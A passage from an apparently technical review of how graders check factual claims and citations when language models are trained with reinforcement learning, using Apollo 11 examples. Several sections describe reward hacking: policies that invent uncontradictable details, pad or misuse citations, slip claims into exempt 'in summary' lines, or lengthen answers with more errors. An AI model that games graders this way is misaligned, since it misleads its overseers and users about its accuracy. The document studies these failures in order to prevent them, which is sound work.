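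An invented event often comes with a date, a name and a reason, which make it sound better founded. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested graders that assess answers about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion. If graders of historical answers react the same way, training could favour confident invention, because adding false detail to the Collins call could make it more likely to pass, while a truthful "the sources don't say" could lose points.

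Newer models are not clearly less prone to such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on graders that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median 2026 grader changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Events after the grader's training data

A grader may also mistake true events for invented ones if they happened after its knowledge cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026), a benchmark published in October 2026, lists January 2026 as the latest provider-reported cutoff among the models it covers. A grader with that cutoff would have no knowledge of events from most of 2026.

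The risk depends on whether the news contradicts what the grader learned in training. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of 1,713 questions for finding where a model's knowledge ends, includes one about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, 8 January 2024. A grader with older training data has learned that Canto is alive, so a true statement of his death conflicts with its knowledge. If a new event changes no earlier fact, it is only unfamiliar, and the grader has to judge whether it sounds plausible.

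These benchmarks test models that answer questions, but direct tests of graders on recent events are lacking. Lee and colleagues offer indirect evidence, since their graders followed a reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on stable ones, perhaps because their own beliefs about such facts were weaker. A reference answer that includes a date may therefore work well for recent events if it covers the claim.

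Without documents from after its training cutoff, a grader can't distinguish real recent events from invented ones. The developer has to choose between the contradiction and support standards. If the grader penalises only claims that contradict its knowledge, the policy can invent recent events without losing points. If it penalises every claim that its knowledge doesn't support, it also punishes real news that the policy found through search.

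## Checking statements against retrieved evidence

A grader can use retrieved documents to check claims that it cannot judge from memory, such as those about events after its training cutoff. An evidence checker retrieves documents and checks the whole answer, or each claim in it, against them. A developer can use the result to score a rubric criterion, such as "Describes an event that did not happen", or use it directly as the reward.

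### One claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for checking long answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim, in this case on Wikipedia.
3. A model reads the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.
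4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives the answer's factual precision.

The test used biographies because they consist mostly of checkable statements. Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, and each contained 26 to 41 claims on average.

Two methods from 2024 extended this to other subjects by searching Google. The earlier one, SAFE, is described in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). It rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense alone, then drops those not worth checking. *VERISCORE* introduces the second method, VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. The model that extracts the claims is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "he" with a name. Three annotators comparing lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. VeriScore then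 uses each claim as a search query and gives the checking model the titles and short extracts of up to ten results, but not the full pages. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

VeriScore also adopts SAFE's formula for rewarding detail as well as precision:

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

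Here $C$ is the number of claims in the answer, $S$ is the number that the evidence supports, and $K$ is the number expected of a full answer. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median across models, which was 21 for questions from a history forum. If an Apollo 11 answer has 19 supported claims and one invented claim, that Collins telephoned an old teacher, it scores 0.927. Deleting the invented claim raises the score to 0.950, and replacing it with a supported one raises it to 0.976. The policy therefore gains slightly by removing the invention.

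### What the documents add

Min and colleagues had the early 2023 version of ChatGPT judge the same claims with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims ChatGPT accepted in biographies written by three systems, next to the share that human checkers found supported.

| Author of the biographies | Human checkers | ChatGPT without passages | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
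| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI, which searches the web | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT judged 90.1% of the claims in its own biographies to be supported, so it must have accepted at least three-quarters of the claims that the human checkers did not find supported. It also ranked its own biographies above PerplexityAI's. A grader that shares the policy's false beliefs can accept its false claims, and providing the passages removed most of this danger.

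These totals can be close to the human result even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. For the InstructGPT biographies, tossing a coin for each claim would give a total of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human result. A small LLaMA model without retrieved passages was hardly closer, at 7.1 points. Training depends on which claims the checker rejects, so a developer should measure the accuracy of individual verdicts. When ChatGPT was given passages, most of its remaining errors were unsupported claims that it accepted.

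The newer graders that Kumar and colleagues tested also performed far better with the source documents than without them. But the researchers gave those graders the right documents, whereas a checker used during training has to find them.

Search results also need interpretation. In *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, GPT-4o alone correctly judged 78% of items from before its training cutoff and 71% of later ones. On the later items, people with a search engine scored between 72.3% and 82.0%, depending on their education. With help from GPT-4o and web retrieval, they scored between 76.7% and 86.7%.

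### Making the check fast enough for training

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, mostly because it handles sentences and claims one after another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta rebuilt it for the training method they first posted in August 2025. Their version extracts claims from all the sentences at once, runs the Google searches without waiting for each to finish, and then judges all the claims in parallel. It averages less than five seconds per answer.

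Meta's training run used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Checking the roughly 16,000 answers one by one would take about 22 days at two minutes each, but less than a day at five seconds each. The faster speed required 32 high-end graphics processors running eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Meta used the same number of processors to update the policy, which had only eight billion parameters.

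Running checks in parallel saves time but does not reduce the number of searches or tokens needed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, timed VeriScore on 50 answers. It took 234.5 seconds per answer in sequence and 10.9 in parallel, using about 33 searches and 334,000 tokens in both cases. At that rate, a training run the size of Meta's would need about half a million searches.

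### The whole answer at once

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) requires less work per answer because all the web searches take place before training. For each question, a program searches Google using an existing answer from the dataset and saves up to ten pages. It discards questions with fewer than three pages.

During training, the policy writes a new answer. A program then divides the saved pages into passages of 512 tokens and keeps the eight ranked highest by BM25, a standard method that favours passages sharing distinctive words with the query. Qwen3-32B, an open model, reads the question, the whole answer and the eight passages together, and any contradiction between the answer and the passages cancels the reward.

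This checker processes two to four times as many answers in the same time as a version of VeriScore that uses the same saved pages, mainly because it reads the evidence only once. That version of VeriScore retrieves four 256-token passages for each claim, or about 20,000 tokens for an answer with 20 claims. The whole-answer checker reads about 4,000 tokens for the same answer.

The grading prompt counts wrong dates, names and numbers as errors, as well as events in the wrong order. It instructs the grader to pass any statement that the passages neither confirm nor contradict, whereas under VeriScore a statement passes only if the evidence supports it.

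Suppose an answer about Apollo 11 contains 20 claims, 19 of which the evidence supports. The table compares the two checkers' results for four versions of the remaining claim, assuming that both find any relevant evidence that exists and read it correctly.

| The remaining claim | Claim by claim (VeriScore) | Whole answer (contradictions only) |
|---|---|---|
| The landing was on 24 July 1969 (false) | Precision falls to 95% | Reward falls to 0 |
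| Apollo 11 had a second moonwalk (invented) | Precision falls to 95% | Reward falls to 0 |
| Collins telephoned an old teacher the week before launch (invented) | Precision falls to 95% | Reward stays at 1 |
| A small-town school held an assembly to watch the landing (true but undocumented online) | Precision falls to 95% | Reward stays at 1 |

VeriScore turns the wrong date into a claim and searches for it. The results should include pages that give 20 July, but probably also pages that mention 24 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 returned to Earth. The checking model has to distinguish this splashdown date from the landing date. The whole-answer checker can fail in a similar way, since BM25 may favour passages that repeat the date in the answer. If all eight retrieved passages are about the splashdown and none mentions the landing date, the checker misses the error.

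VeriScore also searches for the telephone call, finds nothing and counts the claim as unsupported. The other checker never searches for the call because its program collected the pages before the policy invented it. A new search probably wouldn't find a contradiction anyway. This checker can catch the invented second moonwalk only if the saved pages describe the one real moonwalk and that passage is among the eight passages.

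### Where the evidence runs out

In practice, search results rarely contradict a claim outright. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with the Google results for each:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The results support every part | 55% |
| The results contradict at least one part | 2.8% |
| The results leave at least one part open | 40% |
| The results both support and contradict a part | 2.2% |

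Failing every claim that the evidence doesn't support would fail 45% of these claims, while failing only those it contradicts would fail 2.8%. Neither figure measures how many were false. A related sample included the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, so VeriScore counted the claim as unsupported, and the researchers found nothing for or against it even after a long search. They conclude that a failed claim may be invented or may need more evidence than a few search extracts contain. Full pages would settle some of these cases.

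Other invented facts can be detected only by their absence from a complete record. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI. In 13 cases a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim, but in seven the human checker had to read the whole page. One claim was that the actress Julia Faye had appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her. A reader with the full cast list can reject the claim, but a model given only short passages has no way to check that her name is missing from the rest. Human checkers had also wrongly labelled three of the 30 claims as unsupported, typically because the confirming sentence was on a page about something else.

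Evidence is hardest to find for obscure subjects, where models also make the most errors. Min and colleagues found that the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. Chen, Asai and colleagues discard questions with fewer than three retrieved pages. This avoids grading without evidence, but it also removes from training many of the subjects on which a policy is most likely to invent things.

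Sources can also be wrong or disagree. Wikipedia's text credited the film *Kick* with "various" awards for its first-time director, while a table on the same subject listed one. VeriScore's rules treat a claim with evidence on both sides as unsupported, so one inaccurate page can cause a true statement to be marked unsupported. Under the whole-answer method, one such page can cancel the reward for an otherwise perfect answer, because the prompt has no rule for conflicting passages.

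Claim-by-claim checking has a further weakness, which is the split itself:

- **Too little context.** FActScore's extraction produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which does not identify the actor. A search for it could return evidence about someone else.
- **Too many pieces.** SAFE split one statement about Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place". Each easy claim raises precision and makes a real error count for less.
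- **Lost connections.** One answer stated that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the title and the reputation does not show that one led to the other. If the splitter separates them, an invented link between two real events can pass.

Checking the whole answer avoids all three problems, but one model must then detect a single wrong detail in a long text, with only eight passages as evidence for everything in it.

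### Checklists prepared before training

Another way to save time is to retrieve the evidence in advance and turn it into a rubric. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu do this in KLCF, a method from September 2025. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims and compares each with ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist.

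During training, a model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two scores follow:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent}+\text{contradictory}+\text{missing}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent}+\text{contradictory}}$$

Suppose the Apollo checklist has ten items, including the landing date, and an answer gets the other nine right. If the answer omits the date, its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 1. If it wrongly gives 24 July, its recall is still 0.9 but its precision falls to 0.9. A reward that combines recall and precision therefore scores a wrong date lower than a missing one, whereas a criterion that only requires the right date scores them the same.

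The checklist cannot catch the telephone call, because it contains only true statements that the original model made. For everything else in the answer, KLCF relies on a second model that scores how likely each claim is to be true, without searching. Li and colleagues trained this second model on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted and left out those it did not settle. The training data therefore contained few inventions like the call, which Wikipedia does not mention. The model can only judge such inventions by generalising from other kinds of error, so it has much the same limits as a grader that relies on memory.

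The checklist can also miss wrong dates. If the original model gave the wrong landing date in all eight answers, the check against Wikipedia would reject it every time, and no landing date would enter the checklist. The policy could then repeat the error without contradicting any item, although the second model might still mark it down.

In return, checking takes 2.02 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore run in parallel, and reads about 1,450 tokens with no searches. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later training runs.

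### Letting a program compare the dates

Once a rubric contains the right date, a program can check an answer against it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) combine a language model with such programs to grade answers to questions about images. The model finds the relevant value in the answer, and a program compares it with the target. For a date or time, the program converts both values into a standard form and passes the answer only if they are equal. "20 July 1969" would match "July 20, 1969", but "24 July 1969" would fail even if the rest of the answer was well written and on topic.

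The model that extracts the value isn't given the target, so it can't copy the right date into its output by mistake. Yu and colleagues tested this precaution with 250 plausible answers that contained deliberate errors. On the criteria that a program checked, false credit rose from 3.2% to 5.7% when the model was given the target.

They also compared the full system with one in which the model judged every criterion itself. The table shows how often each gave false credit across all criteria, including those that no program can check:

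| Type of answer | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Discusses the question but gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Designed to deceive the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The improvement is modest, partly because a model still has to find the value. The test also combines dates with text, numbers and positions in an image, so it does not show how much the date check contributes. In normal answers, accuracy was about 95% with or without the programs.

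Exact comparison makes some hard date cases harder. Huawei's text check accepts a list of alternatives, but its date check takes a single target, so it could not accept both 20 and 21 July for Armstrong's first step, although each is right in its own time zone. "20 July" without a year would fail too. A missing date gets the same score as a wrong one, but this would be easy to change because the program can detect whether the model found a value. An invented event has no target value, so this kind of program cannot check it.

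### Training with one checker and testing with another

Developers sometimes use one checker for training and another for measuring the result. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use the fast checker only in training. They test the finished policy with the original VeriScore, which runs on different models. This guards against a policy that has merely learned what one set of models accepts. But both checkers follow the same steps and search the same web, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The researchers did not have people check the results because of the cost, citing the estimate of $4 per answer. They acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to the checker's quirks.

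Baidu's researchers do not retrieve evidence during KLCF training, but they test the results with measures that do. This is a harder test of KLCF because the score no longer depends on the second model's estimates of whether claims are true.

Chen, Asai and colleagues train with a reward that penalises only contradictions, but their main test of long answers counts every claim that the retrieved passages do not support. A policy that learned to replace wrong dates with invented details, such as telephone calls that no page mentions, would do well in training and badly on this test. The share of unsupported claims fell, so their policies did not simply switch to inventions that no page could contradict.

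## Requiring citations and grading them

An evidence checker may find no record of Collins's telephone call to his old teacher even if the call took place. A criterion such as "Cites a source for every factual claim" requires the policy to name a page that records the call. The grader then only has to open the page and check whether it mentions the call.

Requiring citations applies the support standard but limits the evidence to the pages that the answer cites. It suits invented events because a policy can't cite a real page that supports them. If the policy leaves the invented call uncited, makes up a source or cites a real page that doesn't mention the call, a careful grader can catch it. As under any support standard, true but obscure stories such as the school assembly can also fail.

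### Four tests of a citation

A full check asks whether a claim that needs a source has one, whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is reliable. The false sentence "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 24 July 1969" could fail any of these tests, depending on its citation:

| Citation | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| None | The claim has no source |
| A magazine article that nobody wrote | The source does not exist |
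| NASA's overview of the mission | The source exists but dates the landing to 20 July |
| A hobby website that also says 24 July | The source supports the claim but is unreliable |

The error in the NASA citation is the easiest to miss, because the page is real, covers the right mission and gives 24 July 1969 as the date of the splashdown. A grader that checked only for a working link would pass the sentence.

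The tests also need different tools. A program can look up whether a source exists, but a model has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim. Reliability is even harder to judge, because the cited page alone rarely shows whether its content is right.

### Rewarding sources that exist

Invented sources remain common even in systems that search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems gave in answers to research questions. It counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open and 3% to 13% were invented. Citing more sources did not make each one more dependable. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many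 searches to write a long report, averaged 113 links per question and had the highest share of invented ones.

A training reward should not treat every dead link as a fabrication. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links did not open, but about two-thirds of those had once led to real pages. Some websites also block automated requests. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclear links in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A program that checks links therefore needs an "undecided" verdict, or it will penalise genuine citations.

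Models can also check their links before they finish an answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, and dead links fell below 1% by their main measure, although by a separate count 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. For capable models, a simple tool can remove most invented links without further training.

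A student project at Stanford University used the existence of sources as a training reward. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to cite medical literature from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly catalogues, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and computed the reward as

$$R=\frac{V-2I}{N}-0.1\,\frac{k}{S}$$

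Here $N$ is the number of references, of which the program found $V$ and failed to find $I$. The answer has $S$ sentences, and $k$ of them have no citation. An answer with no references receives −1.

The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, measured on 40 medical questions with four answers each, then rose to 79.7% by the end of training. Goyal suspects that the policy had drifted too far from the original model.

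Even the best result was mostly a gain in real references, which rose from 168 to 287. Invented references fell only from about 990 to 945.

The formula helps explain this. Since $V$ and $I$ add up to $N$, its main term equals $3V/N-2$, which depends only on the share of references that are real. Doubling the penalty for an invented reference widens the range of scores but does not change how this term ranks answers. The policy can raise the share of real references by adding more of them, without removing any invented ones.

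Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out references. But an answer also gets roughly −1 when a third of its references are real. The average reward was −1.56 before training and peaked at −1.31, so the model would have scored higher by dropping its references. Instead, the average number of references rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. Perhaps the model almost never wrote an answer without references during training, so GRPO had no such answer to reinforce.

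Goyal looked for other kinds of gaming, such as reusing the same references across questions, and found none. One check found that answers with a positive reward had few references before training and a normal number afterwards. This check is weak because there were only three such answers out of 160 before training and four at the best checkpoint.

The policy began to mention the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often, and for one cancer question it learned to name the landmark trials. For a more specialised question, it increasingly cited famous papers on other subjects. The reward could not discourage this, because those papers exist. The program gave a bonus for the right publication year, but a reference with the right title and authors passed even if the year was wrong.

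### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how often a claim has a correct reference that doesn't support it. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the grader checks individual claims. It looks for the cited work, reads the full text where it can, and judges separately whether the reference is correct and whether the work supports the claim.

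One of their examples resembles the NASA citation. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

The table shows failure rates on the research questions. The last column is the share of claims that failed either test, minus bad references.

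| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. For Claude, it also halved the share of claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them. For GPT-5.2, that share hardly changed, so many of its claims may have gained a real source that still didn't support them. A reward that checks only whether a source exists would give those claims full credit. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a low rate of invented sources doesn't establish that the sources support the claims.

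Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model can cite a paper after seeing only its title or a short extract. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which may explain why Claude's content failed less often.

It is also harder to grade whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. On more than 120 claims that two people had checked, the grader agreed with them 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. The two people agreed with each other about content 92.5% of the time. The checking took about ten hours, partly because they had to understand the papers first.

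### Grading support for each claim

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) includes citation support in the training reward. It trains an eight-billion-parameter model to search a collection of documents and write a report with citations. The rubric makes up 50% of the reward, citations 20%, formatting 20% and use of the search tools 10%.

The policy cites passages by labels that come with its search results. A program can therefore detect an invented source by checking whether its label belongs to a retrieved passage. It splits the report into claims, and a grader answers up to two questions about each:

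| Claim | Question for the grader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With a citation | Does the cited text support the claim? (recall) | 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none |
| With a citation | Is the cited text relevant to the claim? (precision) | 1 or 0 |
| Without a citation | Does the claim need one? (recall) | 0 if it does, 1 if it does not |

Claims without a citation automatically get 1 for precision. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of its recall $r$ and precision $p$, $2rp/(r+p)$. The average score over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The rest depends on whether the labels are valid, how evenly the citations are spread and how many different sources the report cites, up to six.

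These prompts are lenient about details. "Fully supported" requires only that most of the information in a statement match the source, and "partially supported" allows a small part to contradict it. For example, a report might cite the NASA page for "Apollo 11, which carried Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins, landed on the Moon on 24 July 1969". Only the date is wrong, so the grader could give recall a full mark. If it gives 0.5 instead, the claim still scores 0.67, while the same sentence with the correct date but no citation scores 0.

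The loss is also small compared with the rest of the reward. In a report with 20 claims, partial support for one of them lowers the reward by 0.002 out of a maximum of 1, and no support lowers it by 0.006. The rubrics average seven criteria, and meeting one of average weight adds about 0.07. If an unsupported claim leads the grader to award such a criterion, the reward rises by far more than the citation penalty lowers it.

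Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by building the rubric from evidence. Their program first collects documents on a topic, and then a model writes both the question and the criteria from them. The grader receives the supporting passages for each factual criterion, so it does not have to rely on memory.

They tested these rubrics on 750 reports in which they had replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The rubrics scored the original report above the altered one in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results. Detecting any one of the errors is enough to lower an altered report's score, so a single wrong date on its own would probably go unnoticed more often. The test also did not add invented events, which are harder to anticipate in a rubric.

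Over 140 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9 to 91.5, and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Its average overall score on three benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 68.3. DR Tulu, the search model with evolving rubrics, reached 88.6 for citation precision and 73.7 for recall after 1,900 steps. The main comparisons in *DEEPRUBRIC* vary how the rubrics are built but keep the citation reward, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

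### Connecting the evidence to the answer

A well-sourced claim can still contribute nothing to the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for questions that take several steps but have one short answer. An example would be "Which university awarded a doctorate to the second person to walk on the Moon during the mission whose command module pilot was born in Rome?"

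Before training, a model breaks such a question into facts with blanks, which serve as the rubric:

- Person A was born in Rome.
- Person A was the command module pilot of mission B.
- Person C was the second person to walk on the Moon during mission B.
- Person C earned a doctorate at university D.

The answer is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Buzz Aldrin earned his doctorate. A reward for the final answer alone would give full marks to a lucky guess. The method, published in January 2026, instead checks the response in three steps:

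1. **Names.** The grader checks whether the response names the people and things in the blanks. A fact remains eligible only if the response fills all its blanks.
2. **Cited pages.** A program gathers the text that the policy saw from the pages it cites, and the grader decides whether this text fully supports each completed fact.
3. **Connection.** Starting from the final answer, a program follows names shared between supported facts. Only the facts it can reach earn credit.

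Suppose a response correctly names Aldrin, Apollo 11 and MIT but gives the physicist Enrico Fermi as person A. Fermi was born in Rome, and the response can cite a page to support this. But no page supports the claim that he flew on Apollo 11, so nothing connects his birthplace to MIT. Only the two facts about Aldrin count, so the response scores 2/4 on the rubric.

The full reward is

$$R=O\left(0.7+0.3\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}\right)$$

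where $O$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $r$ is the share of facts that earned credit, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest such share in the group. If another response supports all four facts, the one that mentions Fermi receives 0.85. If no response supports more than two, it receives the full reward of 1.

A response with the wrong final answer scores 0, however good its citations are. This prevents the policy from earning points for well-sourced facts that lead to a wrong answer. It also means that two wrong responses score the same even if only one of them invents its evidence.

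Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. The table gives average accuracy on four search benchmarks, calculated from their results with a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 28.7% | 37.0% |
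| Reward for the answer and its evidence | 36.6% | 43.0% |

With the 64,000-token limit used in training, rewarding evidence as well as the answer added 5.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. Requiring the policy to document each step therefore improved its answers, perhaps because shortcuts were less likely to succeed.

These scores count only correct final answers, so they miss false statements made along the way. The rubric covers only the facts needed to answer the question. If the response also invented a phone call from Collins to an old teacher before launch, that would not lower the score. A long historical account has no short final answer to start from and may contain many such details, so it also needs a check on every claim.

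### How a policy could game citations

A policy could cite real but irrelevant pages for its claims. A grader can check whether the pages support the claims, but the policy can respond by citing more pages. Zhang, Lv and colleagues judge each fact against all the cited text together, so each extra page adds another chance of support. They limit this by considering at most 20 cited pages. *DEEPRUBRIC* checks relevance claim by claim, which penalises irrelevant citations more directly, though its prompt accepts a passage that supports only "some key points".

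Other parts of the reward can encourage padding again. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, citing six different sources instead of five can raise the reward by as much as 0.003. This is slightly more than the 0.002 that a 20-claim report loses when one claim is only partly supported. A developer can avoid this conflict by rewarding the number of supported claims instead of the number of sources.

A policy could also avoid facts that are hard to source. This is partly the purpose of the requirement, since a policy that can't find any record of Collins's call should usually leave it out. But the requirement also discourages the policy from covering local history and recent discoveries, and from using sources that are not online. The policy could also favour encyclopedias over original research, since they are easier to open and summarise. The drift towards famous journals in Goyal's project shows how quickly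 a reward can change what a model cites, even when fame is not one of the reward's criteria.

Rubric criteria that reward less accessible facts would reduce this pressure. A developer could also deduct less for an unsourced claim if the answer openly states that no source was found. *DEEPRUBRIC* already exempts transitions and summaries of earlier cited claims. Such exemptions need a grader that checks the content, because a policy could put "in summary" before an invented claim to make it look exempt.

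Good citations do not protect against errors in the sources, such as the wrong landing date on the hobby website. Neither *DEEPRUBRIC* nor *Chaining the Evidence* includes a separate test of source reliability. In training, the *DEEPRUBRIC* policy searches only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, which keeps out most poor sources. But the policy is evaluated on the open web, where it has to choose between good and bad pages without having been rewarded for doing so in training.

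A criterion could name acceptable kinds of source or require two independent ones for a disputed date. The second requirement is hard to enforce because websites often copy from each other. The grader can also search independently for pages that contradict the cited one, since the policy isn't rewarded for citing them. If the grader still misses the error, the citation at least lets a reader trace the date to the hobby website and compare it with NASA's.

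## What happens when factual criteria are added to a training rubric

The simplest way to use a grader's judgement of factual accuracy in training is to add a criterion for it to the rubric, whether the grader relied on memory, search results or a cited page. Ryu and colleagues tested this in October 2026. Earlier that year, other researchers had found that training on ordinary rubrics can add false statements to a model's answers even when the grader applies the criteria well.

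### A higher rubric score with more false statements

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the problem in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two graders. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, these three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

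The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four, so a fall of 0.85 is a little under one extra wrong claim per answer. Over the same training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

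The extra length may explain most of the extra errors. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 questions through eight stages of training. As answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed (−0.01). Each claim was therefore probably about as reliable as before, though readers of the longer answers would still see more wrong ones.

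Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to rubrics that give most of their weight to required content and little to faults. They call their evidence correlational, and they trained only one model in each setting. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model by the Chinese company Baichuan, gives a similar account of the model's predecessor, which relied mainly on rubric rewards. Once the predecessor met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details that could earn small gains in reward, which raised the risk of false statements.

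Factual criteria, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", made up 3.6% of the rubric weight in the May experiment. The rate at which answers met these criteria rose from 36.2% to 39.1% during training, although graders without the rubric found more errors. A grader working through a long list of criteria may look for errors less carefully than one instructed to count them. In an extreme example from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a medical answer with a hundredfold dose error scored almost the same as the safe version under the same rubric and grader.

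The preference for the original model also depends on how the comparison is set up. The graders were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it favours the original model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with models from the Qwen3 family and two graders, neither of which saw a rubric. In medicine, the graders preferred the original model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. The preference is therefore much better supported in medicine than in science.

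### Adding a general criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested three remedies for others to test: changing the weights, adding negative criteria and updating the rubric during training. Ryu and colleagues tested versions of all three on the same model, using 12,519 medical training questions from RubricHub, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader.

The first test added two general criteria to every rubric. One required every claim to be correct and supported, with nothing fabricated, and the other required every part of the answer to be necessary. In the second test, a language model raised the weights of the absence-based criteria. The third used OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria during training.

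GPT-5.4 then graded answers to 1,391 new questions. Precision here is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary, so it is stricter than factual precision. The last row shows results for FORK, the researchers' own reward.

| Training reward | Precision | Coverage | Factual correctness (1–7) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6% | 22.6% | 4.90 | 2,432 |
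| Standard rubric | 25.5% | 35.7% | 3.77 | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 27.6% | 37.6% | 3.76 | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria reweighted | 24.2% | 36.4% | Not reported | 9,106 |
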